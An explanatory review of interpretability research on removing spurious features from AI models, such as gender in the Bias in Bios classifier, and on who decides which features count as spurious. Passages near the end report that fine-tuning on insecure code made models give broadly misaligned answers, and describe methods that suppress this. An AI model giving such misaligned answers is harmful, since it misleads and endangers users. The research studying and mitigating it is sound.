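# Who Decides Which Internal Features of an AI Model Count as Spurious Before They Are Removed

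## How a feature is removed from a model, and where someone must judge

A classifier is a machine learning model that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes. It can learn to use anything in those examples that correlates with the label, whether or not its builders intended it to. In an example from interpretability researcher Samuel Marks's *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, every chest X-ray showing pneumonia in the training data comes from hospital A and every clear one from hospital B, so the model learns to tell the hospitals apart. Researchers call the hospital a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but someone judges that the model should not use it. Signs of infected lung tissue would be a core feature, which people accept as legitimate evidence. A decision rule that relies on spurious features is called a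 shortcut.

Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, has produced tools that find features inside a model and switch them off. The tools work on any feature, so a person, or another model standing in for one, has to decide which features the model ought to rely on. That decision depends on the task, the setting and what people think is fair. For example, a pronoun in a biography is the main clue to the subject's gender but a distraction for someone who wants to know the subject's job.

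### Features, latents and probes

A language model turns each token in a text (a word or a piece of a word) into a long list of numbers and transforms that list layer by layer. These numbers are the model's activations. An internal feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a property of the input, such as "the text mentions a woman".

Single numbers in the list, which researchers call neurons, can be hard to match to any such property. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, asked human raters to score how interpretable various units were on a scale from 0 to 100. For a model that classifies biographies, the most influential neurons averaged 36.0. Units from a sparse autoencoder averaged 81.5. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites a list of activations x as a sum:

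x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a fixed direction, each f is how strongly that direction is present in this particular input, b is a constant, and ε is what the sum leaves out. Training penalises a large ε, and it also penalises large strengths so that only a few of the f's are nonzero at once. Each direction, together with its strength, is called a latent. The autoencoders in this work had 64 times as many latents as there were numbers in the activation, and ε still accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance. Latents come without names, so someone has to look at the texts that activate each one and decide what it stands for.

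A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property. If a probe can tell from the activations whether a biography describes a man or a woman, the activations contain that information, though the model may not use it. Gender is also the usual example of a protected attribute, a characteristic on which law or morality restricts unequal treatment. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) describes protected attributes as "attributes for which we want to ensure fairness". The word "want" makes a human aim part of the definition.

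This section also uses two terms from causal theory. A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The graph for a biography might have one arrow from the subject's gender to the pronouns and another from the subject's profession to the words about work. An intervention, written do(P = p), sets a variable to a value from outside, which differs from observing that it has that value. Reading "she" in a biography is some evidence that the subject is a nurse, because most nurses are women, but editing a professor's biography to say "she" throughout doesn't change the professor's job. Interventions are easy inside a neural network, because the computation is itself a causal graph and a researcher can overwrite any activation and run the rest of the model again.

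### Ablation, concept removal and better data

Ablation sets a feature to zero, or to its average value, so that the rest of the model can no longer use it. It changes only that feature, so any other features that carry the same information remain in the model.

Concept removal goes further, changing the activations so that a whole concept, such as gender, can no longer be read from them. It succeeds if a probe fails to detect the concept in the changed activations. One such method is LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023 and applied to gender bias.

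Another approach is to leave the activations alone and retrain the model on better data. Orgad and colleagues compared several ways of doing this for a model that guesses people's professions from their biographies. "Scrubbing" deletes first names and words like "she" and "husband" from the training texts. "Subsampling" throws out examples until each profession has as many men as women. To measure bias in the model's outputs, they calculated the gap between the shares of women and men classified correctly in each profession, then correlated that gap with the percentage of women in the profession. Subsampling reduced the correlation from 0.76 to 0.32, but a probe could still extract gender from the activations nearly as easily as before. When Orgad and colleagues retrained only the model's last layer, the correlation rose back to 0.70. They call such debiasing superficial. Scrubbing hid gender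 from the probe better than subsampling did, but it reduced bias in the outputs less.

Better data is still the first thing to try, and *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* recommends it over interpretability wherever it is available. In the X-ray case, getting better data might mean moving sick patients between hospitals.

All these methods require someone to decide what to remove, but at different stages. Someone who balances a dataset by gender has already chosen gender, and erasing a concept usually requires collecting labels for it first. Marks and colleagues point out that nearly all earlier work on spurious features needs "disambiguating" labelled data, in which the unwanted signal predicts the label less well than the wanted one. Their own method does not need such data. Partway through the procedure, a person looks at the features the model is using and decides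 whether to remove each one.

### SHIFT, step by step

The method is called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), and the paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. Its test case comes from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which collected 397,340 short professional biographies in 28 occupations from a public archive of web pages and inferred each subject's gender from the pronouns. The task is to predict the occupation from the rest of the text.

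Marks and colleagues kept two of the occupations and built two datasets. In the first, the ambiguous set, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The second, the balanced set, has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. They trained a classifier on the ambiguous set alone by putting a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Then they took the following steps.

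First they looked for the latents that drive the classifier. For each latent they estimated its indirect effect,

IE = m(x | do(f = 0)) − m(x)

where x is a biography, f is the strength of the latent and m measures how badly the classifier does on x (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label). In words: force the latent to zero, run the model, and see how much worse or better the answer gets. Doing this separately for every latent would take too long, so they approximated it from gradients, which cover many latents at once. They kept the latents above a threshold, which Marks calls arbitrary in a companion post, *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers*. That left 67.

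Next they inspected the 67 latents by hand. For each one, they read the passages in a large general collection of text that activated it most strongly, and checked which words became more or less likely when they ablated it. One latent responded to female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words such as "husband" and "née". They reasoned that it probably contributed to the reliance on gender, so they marked it for removal. Another responded to "RN" (registered nurse) and "nurse", so they reasoned that it probably had to do with the profession and kept it. In all, they judged 55 latents irrelevant to the task and kept 12. Later benchmarks use a language model for this inspection, as *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) does.

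They then set the 55 latents to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear layer on the same ambiguous data, with the 55 latents still at zero, to recover some of the performance they may have lost through ablation.

The table gives the accuracies, in percent, that Marks and colleagues measured on the balanced set. "Gender" is the share of biographies on which the classifier's answer matches the subject's gender, counting "professor" as man and "nurse" as woman. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

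| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the ambiguous set, unedited | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Probe restricted to 20 chosen concepts | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT, 55 latents ablated | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 latents picked with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons picked with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
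| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The unedited classifier is mostly a gender classifier. Because the four groups are the same size, we can calculate from the first row that it correctly identified the profession of about 99% of the male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of the female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT and retraining, those figures are roughly 95% and 91%. This is about as good as training on balanced data, but doesn't require finding any biographies of male nurses.

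Marks and colleagues checked the human judgment against a selection that used the labels, ablating the 55 latents that contributed most to gender accuracy on the balanced set. Profession accuracy was 88.5% under both selections. The worst group did better under the human selection, at 76.0% against 62.9%, because the errors fell more evenly across the groups. Gender accuracy was almost the same in both cases, so the humans had not removed more gender information. The worst-group gap should not carry much weight, since the test covered one small model and one pair of professions. The equal profession accuracy is more interesting because it shows that people reading the latents could identify the ones that carried gender about as well as the label-based selection did.

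That finding is about recognising gender, though. The check with labelled data relies on the same premise as the human inspectors' judgements, that the gender latents are the ones to remove, so it could not have shown that the premise was wrong.

For the row with 20 chosen concepts, the researchers listed in advance what the classifier may use, rather than what to remove. They picked keywords such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "sabbatical", and trained a probe whose only inputs are how close a biography is to each one. Choosing which evidence to permit takes the same kind of judgment as choosing which to forbid. This method did somewhat worse here, perhaps because 20 words leave out a lot that is relevant.

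The researchers tried inspecting neurons instead of latents, but essentially none were interpretable. They could not tell which neurons to remove, so they gave up on the comparison.

### Which signal was the intended one

Marks and colleagues argue that a feature can be spurious even if it predicts the label reliably outside the training data, because "the problem with unintended signals is that they are *unintended*". In the ambiguous set, gender predicts the label perfectly, so checking predictions against labels would not expose it.

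Take two rules, "answer nurse if the biography describes a nurse" and "answer nurse if the biography describes a woman". On the ambiguous set, they give the same answer for every biography and make no mistakes. *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers* calls two classifiers behaviorally identical relative to a distribution of inputs when they agree on every input from it. Any score computed from the answers and labels of such data will be the same for both. The rules give different answers only for male nurses and female professors, and the training data contain none, so the data can't settle whether the target is profession or gender. Without intervention, the training process mostly favoured gender, but the researchers call the task profession classification, and the rest of the procedure follows from that name.

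Every labelled dataset leaves some questions unanswered, and people settle them with common sense. In this case the common sense is hard to fault, because a system that reads biographies to find out people's jobs should not call a man a professor because he is a man. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who built the dataset with online recruiting in mind, gave a concrete reason to care. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in their test data. One of their classifiers recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up only 11.6% of the surgeons it found. A recruiter who relied on it would have seen a smaller share of women than the data contained. But this argument is about what happens to people when someone uses the classifier. The ambiguous set contains no information about that, and the argument would not apply to a historian who wanted to count how many biographies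 describe women.

The procedure can remove either gender or profession signals. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) uses a benchmark that grew out of the same idea and has two settings. In one, the experimenter ablates the latents most tied to gender to raise profession accuracy. In the other, the experimenter ablates the latents most tied to profession to raise gender accuracy. The choice of setting depends on which accuracy is lower to begin with. That rule is sensible for testing autoencoders, where all that matters is having room to improve. But the procedure has little to do with which signal is spurious, since "nurse" is the shortcut in one setting and the right answer in the other.

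The balanced test set does not settle the question either. It was built with as many male nurses as female ones, so gender is no help in predicting profession. A classifier that predicts either one perfectly scores 50% on the other. Anyone who reads the fall in gender accuracy from 87.4% to 54.0% as an improvement must already believe that gender should not count. The people who ablated the latents believed this, and they also designed the score. The numbers do show that the edit carried out their decision, when it could easily have failed by leaving enough gender information for the classifier to pick up again on retraining.

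### Deleting the words instead

A cruder tool that carries out the same decision about gender does about as well, as one would expect if the decision matters this much. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, reports a replication that first narrows down where the effect comes from. Of the 55 ablated latents, 10 sit right after the embedding layer, where the model has looked up each token but has not yet combined it with its neighbours. Ablating only those 10 gave a profession accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, not far below the full method before retraining. Ablating the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%. This suggests that much of what SHIFT removed was the classifier's access to particular words.

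The replication then dropped the autoencoders and instead deleted pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered titles from the ambiguous biographies. A new probe trained on the remaining text reached 93.7% on profession and 89.2% on the worst group, against 93.1% and 89.0% for SHIFT with retraining. However, the new probe used an earlier layer of the model. On the layer that Marks and colleagues had used, deleting words gave 86.5%, well above the unedited classifier but short of SHIFT. Word deletion therefore seems to match SHIFT if one can choose the layer.

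One commenter on the post agrees with the criticism but notes that SHIFT can reveal a spurious correlation nobody had noticed, whereas a person who deletes words has to know beforehand which ones to delete. That advantage would matter if the shortcut were a surprise, but in the biographies it was already known. De-Arteaga and colleagues had deleted first names, pronouns and titles because of it in 2019.

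Their results also show that deleting words still requires judgment. With the explicit indicators gone, a classifier using word counts could still guess the subject's gender within an occupation 65.5% of the time, and a neural network 68.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the deletion to the curtain that orchestras hang in front of auditioning musicians, which does not stop the jury from hearing the candidates' shoes. They conclude that deleting every word that correlates with gender would not be feasible because there are too many. They suggest that the remaining differences may come from how men and women describe themselves, or from different specialisations within an occupation. If female surgeons mention paediatrics more often than male surgeons do, for example, the word is both a clue to gender and a fact about the person's work, and whoever draws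 up the list of words to delete has to decide which to treat it as. An inspector looking at a latent for paediatrics would face the same choice.

Another commenter rejects the whole exercise, arguing that "Datasets that reflect reality can't reasonably be called 'biased'". The ambiguous set in this experiment does not reflect reality, because the researchers made it by leaving out all the male nurses and female professors, so the objection does not apply to it. The objection is stronger against the full collection of biographies, where the imbalance between the sexes comes from the web pages themselves. Neither ablation nor word deletion can settle whether it is fair for an accurate statistic about a group to count against a member of it.

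A person decided that gender was spurious, after the autoencoder had made the model's gender detectors visible. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, accurately describes this step as a human removing the parts that respond to "irrelevant stimuli", such as detectors of feminine pronouns. After that judgment, ablating 55 latents, ablating only 10 of them, or running a search-and-delete over the text each moved the classifier most of the way from predicting gender to predicting profession.

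The replication post argues that the test of SHIFT is too easy, but it does not conclude that SHIFT is a bad method. It says researchers have worked on how well a method can separate concepts but have thought too little about which concepts need separating. Gender and profession are easy to tell apart, and so are the sentiment of a product review and the type of product. The post suggests testing whether a method can separate doing what a person wants from doing what looks good to that person.

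Marks expected from the start that some pairs of features would be hard to tell apart. In *Discriminating behaviorally identical classifiers*, he imagines a model that knows more than any human, and a classifier built on it that labels statements as true or false. One of the classifier's features is active for statements that smart humans would accept, and another is active for statements that are true. The two respond alike on every statement that humans can check, and an inspector who reads the passages that activate them will see the same passages. Marks expects the inspection step to "completely fail" in such a case, because telling desired features from undesired ones would be as hard as the original problem of telling good classifiers from bad ones.

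## Who has labelled features as spurious in published work

The people who labelled the latents in SHIFT had also designed the task, so they already knew that gender was the unwanted signal. Other researchers have left the labelling to crowd workers, language models, a formula, or practitioners who did not know what was wrong with the model. In each case, someone still had to choose what to ask and how to turn the answer into a label.

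| Labeller | Question | A feature counts as spurious if | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five crowd workers | Where in the image does the feature respond? | at least three answer "background" or "a separate object" | Legitimate evidence lies on the object itself |
| One researcher, checked by another | Does the feature show something other than the object? | it meets three visual criteria and both agree | A label is right only if the object is in the picture |
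| Individual practitioners | Which concepts would you remove? | that user removes it | Common sense about the class is a good guide |
| A language model | Is this latent related to the wanted concept? | it scores 0 out of 4 | Someone already knows which concept is wanted |
| A column of labels in a dataset | None | it is among the latents that best predict that column | The column is unwanted |
| Weight changes during fine-tuning | None | it is the strongest single pattern of change | Unwanted signals surprise the model more than the task does |

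### Crowd workers and the location of a feature

The largest of these efforts used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, define a core feature as one that is "always a part of the object definition" and a spurious feature as one that often appears with the object but is not part of it, such as the fingers in photographs of a band aid.

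They began with the neurons in the second-to-last layer of an image classifier. Its training had included deliberately misleading images, which tends to make single neurons easier to interpret. They measured each neuron's contribution to a class score by multiplying its average activation by the weight connecting it to that class, then kept the five neurons that contributed most to each class.

They then paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, ten cents per judgment. Each worker saw the five images that activated the neuron most strongly, a heatmap of where in each image it responded, and altered copies that exaggerated what it responded to. The worker also saw a description of the class with three example photographs, and had to say whether the red part of the heatmap lay on the main object, on a separate object or on the background. Five workers judged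 each pair of class and neuron, and the majority decided.

The first study covered 232 classes, and the votes labelled 160 of 1,160 class-feature pairs as spurious. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) asked workers the same question about the remaining classes. This brought the total labelled spurious to 630 of 5,000 pairs, spread over 357 classes. For 15 classes, all five features were labelled spurious.

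The workers judged where each feature was, but Singla and Feizi had already decided which locations made a feature spurious. An earlier version of the question defined a spurious feature as one that could disappear without changing what the object is. Workers then labelled a dog's limbs spurious, since a dog without visible legs is still recognisably a dog. Singla and Feizi rewrote the definition so that limbs would count as core. Their instructions also gave examples, telling workers that a branch is not part of a bird and that graffiti is not part of a freight car.

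The standard works poorly for objects that people recognise by their surroundings. In the first study, workers marked all five features as spurious for three classes: space bar, miniskirt and seatbelt. Singla and Feizi take this as a warning that a model can be accurate "for all the wrong reasons". But a space bar cut out of its photograph is a blank strip of plastic. A person would also identify it by its place below the letter keys, which the location rule treats as separate objects. Ablating everything the workers marked would remove the classifier's five strongest features for the class, and it is hard to say what the classifier should use instead.

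Other cases favour the rule. *Corner Cases* (2025) edited the objects out of ImageNet photographs and found that classifiers still recognised classes such as snorkel, volleyball and bobsled. Anyone searching for pictures of snorkels would call that a mistake. However, surroundings can also be the best evidence for an object that is present but hard to see. Singla and colleagues describe a photograph of a match in which most of the stick lies outside the frame. The classifier got it right because of the flame, which counts as spurious for the class "matchstick". For this reason, they warn against removing spurious features completely.

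A feature is also labelled spurious or core only in relation to a class. One neuron that responds to mountains is spurious for Alpine ibex, marmot and ski, but core for volcano and valley. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of water, which is spurious for an otter but not for a lakeshore. Setting the mountain neuron to zero for every class would therefore remove good evidence for volcanoes, while cutting only its connection to the ibex class would keep that evidence.

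Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their approach may fail for signals that have no location in the image, such as gender or race. Wang and colleagues had some success with race when they applied the same technique to photographs of celebrities sorted by hair colour. They found a feature that responded to faces instead of hair, and the faces that activated it most had similar skin colour. The location rule works here because the class is defined by one part of the image, the hair. It works less well for another of their datasets, where the classes are genders and races. They list a suit and tie as a spurious feature for "male" and glasses as one for "Indian". Few people would object to either label, but it is unclear what "part of the main object" means when the class is a social category.

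Wang and colleagues say their method gives a person "agency to decide which of these cues model performance should be invariant to". The crowd workers had no such agency because they could only report a location. Wang and colleagues also suggest automating the human step where cost matters.

### A stricter rule from two researchers

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, write that "a proper definition of spurious features is difficult" and focus on harmful ones. They count a spurious feature as harmful if it alone is enough to make the classifier predict the class when the object is absent. For example, a bird feeder is harmful in this sense if the classifier labels an image of a feeder with no hummingbird as "hummingbird".

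Instead of single neurons they used combinations of neurons that capture how images within a class differ from one another. A machine learning researcher looked at ten of these for every ImageNet class, spending about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours in all. The researcher marked a combination as spurious if it met three conditions:

- An image generated from a plain grey square to activate the combination mainly showed something other than the class object.
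- The five training images that activated it most all contained that thing.
- The heatmaps lay mostly off the class object.

This produced 337 spurious features. A second person checked them, and the team dropped any on which the two people disagreed, leaving 322 in 233 classes.

The lower total does not mean that the crowd workers were too quick to label features spurious, because the two projects used different classifiers and one examined ten combinations per class while the other examined five neurons. When Neuhaus and colleagues examined five combinations in the crowd study's classifier and applied looser criteria, they found more spurious features than the workers had. The bird feeder was among those the earlier study had missed. How researchers divide up the model's activations therefore affects which features get judged.

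Neuhaus and colleagues also tested whether the features they labelled spurious misled classifiers, which a vote on location can't show. They collected real photographs that showed the suspect feature without the object, and four classifiers still gave the photographs the object's class label. They labelled bird feeders as hummingbirds, even with a bee on the feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. This is good evidence that the classifiers are making a mistake, and it doesn't depend on anyone's view of what belongs to a hummingbird.

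Calling these features spurious depends on the view that a label is correct only if the object is visible. ImageNet's labels do not always meet that standard. When Neuhaus and colleagues removed the positive contributions of their spurious features from one classifier, its accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. They call this "a rather positive effect", because in classes such as "puck" and "balance beam" the object is often outside the cropped picture. The classifier had been predicting "puck" from the rest of the scene. Those predictions were correct by ImageNet's labels, so calling the loss an improvement means overruling the labels.

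### Practitioners who prune concepts

The labellers in the studies above answered narrow questions about images, but Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, asked people directly what to remove. A concept bottleneck model scores an input on a list of named concepts, such as "stripes" or "dog", then predicts the class from a weighted sum of the scores. The researchers showed how to convert an existing classifier into this form. Pruning a concept means setting its weight to zero for a given class.

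The experimenters built nine scenarios in which training and test images differed. In one, every training photograph of a keyboard also contained a cat, but no test photograph did. Thirty volunteers, all machine learning practitioners or researchers, saw the classification task and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class. They did not know which correlation the experimenters had planted, and they saw no accuracy figures until they had finished all nine scenarios. On average, a volunteer pruned 3.65 concepts per scenario in 34 seconds.

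Average accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%. Removing the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%, so the gain came from which concepts the users chose to remove. An automatic procedure that used the test data to choose the most helpful concepts to remove reached 74.0%, only slightly higher than the users achieved with half a minute and no data.

Each user edited a separate copy of the model, without a vote on what to prune. All 30 users improved the model on average across the scenarios, but only eight improved it in every one. The users evidently disagreed about what to prune, or at least some pruned things they should have kept.

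This study gives the best support for leaving the decision to informed common sense. However, the experimenters built a right answer into the scenarios, and it was easy to accept because hardly anyone thinks a cat is evidence of a keyboard. The accuracy figures don't show what 30 practitioners would do with a concept that some people consider relevant and others consider unfair.

### Language models and dataset labels in place of the inspector

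*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* introduces the Spurious Correlation Removal benchmark, which turns SHIFT into an automatic score for sparse autoencoders. The benchmark has two versions, each of which replaces the human inspector with something different.

Both start, like SHIFT, with a classifier trained on biased data such as the ambiguous set of biographies. They rank latents by a contribution score,

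I = (d · P)(a₊ − a₋)

where d is the latent's direction, P holds the weights of a probe, and a₊ and a₋ are the latent's average strengths on texts with and without the property that the probe predicts. A latent scores highly if it pushes the probe's answer and is also more active for one class than for the other.

In one version, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet inspects the latents. It receives the five passages that activate a latent most, the five words the latent promotes most, and some worked examples. It then rates how closely the latent relates to each concept on a scale from 0 to 4. The benchmark ablates the high-ranking latents that are unrelated to the wanted concept, meaning those rated below 1.

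The other version doesn't require anyone to inspect the latents. The researchers train a second probe on the dataset's gender labels and ablate the N latents that contribute most to it. The choice of latents now depends on the labels rather than on a person's reading of each latent, but someone still had to decide that gender was spurious. As the previous section described, the same benchmark can be run with the roles of gender and profession exchanged.

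The final score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

S = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a probe trained on unbiased data − accuracy before)

On Marks and colleagues' figures for profession, SHIFT with human inspectors and no retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. Scores with and without the language model's judgments correlate at 0.81 across autoencoders. The language model's judgments therefore make only a moderate difference to how autoencoders rank, which is unsurprising because both versions take the wanted concept as given.

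A more basic problem is that the score may not measure an autoencoder's quality. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the score in several ways. With 500 latents ablated, it fell as the autoencoders received more training. With the usual ten ablated, it fell for two of the four.

Chanin also built artificial activations from 16,384 known features, to check how well an autoencoder recovers them. With ten latents ablated, the benchmark's ranking of 35 autoencoders correlated at 0.65 with the true ranking. With 100 the correlation was −0.15, and with 500 it was −0.64, so better autoencoders tended to get worse scores. Even with ten ablated, a perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones, and Chanin advises against using the benchmark.

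The perfect autoencoder may have done poorly partly because the rule ablates a fixed number of latents. If one latent captures the spurious feature exactly, the other nine that the rule ablates must be something else, and a human inspector would have left them alone. The artificial test also shows how little "spurious" means inside the benchmark, since one task treats feature 317 as the target and feature 1,422 as spurious even though neither stands for anything.

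Given these results, a high score on the benchmark is weak evidence that an autoencoder would help someone who had to label latents. The results do not show that people label latents badly, because the benchmark involves no human labellers.

Language models can also propose which features might be spurious. *SpurLens* (2025) used GPT-4 to list 32 potentially spurious features for each of 100 ImageNet classes, then measured which of them most affected models that process both images and text. For the tench, a freshwater fish, the top feature was a net for one model, a dock for another, a fishing rod for a third and reeds for two more. The measurements can establish that a model depends on reeds, but not that it shouldn't, which was settled when GPT-4 put reeds on the list.

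### Reading candidates from weight changes

Every approach so far needs somebody to recognise the unwanted signal or have labels for it, which is a serious limitation when the signal comes as a surprise. For example, Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model (training it further) on a small set of insecure code also made it give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) propose GRASP, a method that looks for such signals without labels.

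They fine-tune the model once and examine how its weights have changed. At each place in the network the change is a matrix, and a standard decomposition splits it into simple patterns that each map one direction in the input to one direction in the output. They treat the strongest pattern as the candidate for the spurious signal. They then discard the fine-tuned model and fine-tune the original again, subtracting from each training update the part that lies along this pattern. The model keeps any reliance it already had on the pattern, but it can't learn to rely on it more.

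The guarantee that this finds the right pattern depends on an assumption about what each training example contributes to the change:

g = α u vᵀ + μ + ξ

Here u vᵀ is the unwanted pattern, α is its strength in this example, μ is the average contribution of the task, and ξ is the variation from example to example. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues assume that the unwanted signal has the same form in every example and differs only in strength. They also assume that the task is complex, so that μ is spread over r patterns of similar size. Under the heading "Spurious means surprising", they assume that the unwanted signal is much stronger than the task. They reason that the original model did not predict that the signal would accompany the task, so it has more to learn from the signal.

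Under these assumptions, the overlap between the pattern they find and the true one is at least

1 − 2‖μ‖ / (ᾱ√r)

minus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows, where ᾱ is the average of α and ‖μ‖ is the size of μ. An overlap of 1 is perfect. If the unwanted signal is ten times as strong as the task and the task has 25 parts, the bound is 0.96. If the task is three times as strong as the unwanted signal, the bound is −0.2, which guarantees nothing because an overlap can't be negative.

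When a correlation is natural, the original model already expects the two things to go together. Data that pairs them then teaches it little, so α is small and the guarantee disappears. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues regard this as the right outcome, because there is then no dominant spurious factor to identify. But the decomposition always has a strongest pattern, even when the assumptions don't hold, so someone has to look at that pattern and decide what it is. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues call for "domain-informed judgment" at this step about whether the correlation is worth removing.

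Surprise is also a doubtful substitute for that judgment. A language model trained on a lot of text about nurses probably already assigns a high probability to their being women. Fine-tuning data that linked nursing to women would then produce little surprise, and the method could easily miss the feature that SHIFT set out to remove. Conversely, if a company fine-tuned a model to answer in an unusual house style, that style would be consistent across examples and produce high surprise, so it could appear as the strongest pattern even though the company wanted it.

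GRASP did well in experiments where Gilligan-Lee and colleagues expected the assumptions to hold. After ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code, 4.0% of a model's coherent answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 0.0% with GRASP. The model still wrote insecure code in 92.3% of tests with GRASP, compared with 93.9% without it. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on financial advice from Reddit, mostly from posts that GPT-4o had classified as right-leaning. The probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics rose from 0.336 to 0.473 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.397 with GRASP.

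A third experiment used a dataset of subtly wrong medical advice. The researchers treated the bad medical advice as the task to preserve and misaligned answers on other subjects as the spurious part. The mathematics is the same whichever part is harmful, so this is a reasonable way to test whether the method can separate the two, but the resulting model would be unsuitable for giving medical advice.

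Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. Before fine-tuning, a person or a language model examines candidate directions in the activations and picks out those that represent an unwanted concept. The candidates can be latents of a sparse autoencoder or the directions along which the activations vary most. The researchers then fine-tune the model with the chosen directions ablated. In the comparison on insecure code, the autoencoder version left 2.4% of answers misaligned and had a task score of 87.3%, while the other version left 0.5% misaligned and scored 84.8%. GRASP did better on both measures, but concept ablation has the advantage that somebody has said what is being removed and can defend the choice.

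### How far labellers agree

Few of these researchers measured disagreement, and none measured it fully. Singla and Feizi asked workers to give reasons and rate their confidence, and released the anonymised answers. But their labels record only the majority vote, so a feature gets the same label whether the workers split three to two or all five agreed.

In the study by Neuhaus and colleagues, the second labeller rejected 15 of the 337 features that the first had marked as spurious, or about 4%. This probably understates their disagreement, because the second labeller didn't check the unmarked features and so couldn't catch any spurious ones the first had missed.

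The clearest figure comes from *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, which compares the language model's ratings with human ratings of 60 examples. It uses Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.44 for whether a latent related to gender and 0.58 for whether it related to profession. If two raters would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.44 means they agree 72% of the time. The researchers considered this level of agreement good enough for their benchmark. It is not very high for concepts as familiar as gender and profession, especially since the researchers had already adjusted the instructions after looking at disagreements.

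Kappa here measures agreement about what a latent represents, not about whether a model should use it. Two inspectors of the biography classifier could agree that a latent responds to paediatrics and still disagree about whether to remove it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues came closer to studying such disagreements by asking users what to remove, but they compared the accuracy of the edited models rather than the concepts the users chose. None of these studies counted disagreements about what to remove.

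## Causal definitions of a spurious feature

Everyone who labelled features in these studies relied on some idea of what belongs to the task. The statistical definition of "spurious" appears not to require such an idea. Statisticians call a correlation spurious if it is not causal, meaning that it arose by chance or because a third variable affects both variables. If that definition suited machine learning, an inspector could decide what to do about a latent for paediatrics by identifying the causal relationships involved.

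### Tides and moonlight

In 1897 the statistician Karl Pearson applied the term "spurious" to correlations that arithmetic creates. If x, y and z are unrelated quantities, the ratios x/z and y/z still tend to rise and fall together, because both contain z. The economist Herbert Simon gave the term its causal meaning in 1954, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl later expressed it in causal graphs. Few machine learning papers use this causal meaning, but it is standard in most of science.

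Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, illustrate the causal definition with the tides. The phase of the moon affects both the tide's range and the night's brightness. A barrier that held back the tide would not darken the sky, so the correlation between tide and brightness is spurious. Bell and Wang point out that a model could still predict changes in the tide fairly well from the brightness of the nights.

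### Symptoms are not causes

The argument for removing non-causal features goes as follows:

1. A correlation between a feature and a label is spurious if the feature does not cause the label.
2. A model should not use spurious correlations.
3. So a model should not use features that do not cause the label.

Medical diagnosis is a counterexample. A fever does not cause influenza, and a white patch on an X-ray does not cause pneumonia. Both are effects of the disease. A doctor who ignored effects could diagnose only from causes, such as contact with someone who was ill. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, argue that most machine learning tasks are "anti-causal", meaning that the model infers causes from their effects. The biographies are an example, because people write "RN" about someone who is already a nurse. A rule that permitted only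 causes would delete both the pronoun latents and the "RN" latent that Marks and colleagues kept.

One repair is to use the statisticians' definition, in which a correlation is spurious when neither thing causes the other. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), a study of AI agents that store memories of past tasks, treats an association as spurious if it does not reflect a true arrow in the causal graph. By this definition, a fever is not a spurious sign of the disease that causes it, because an arrow runs from the disease to the fever.

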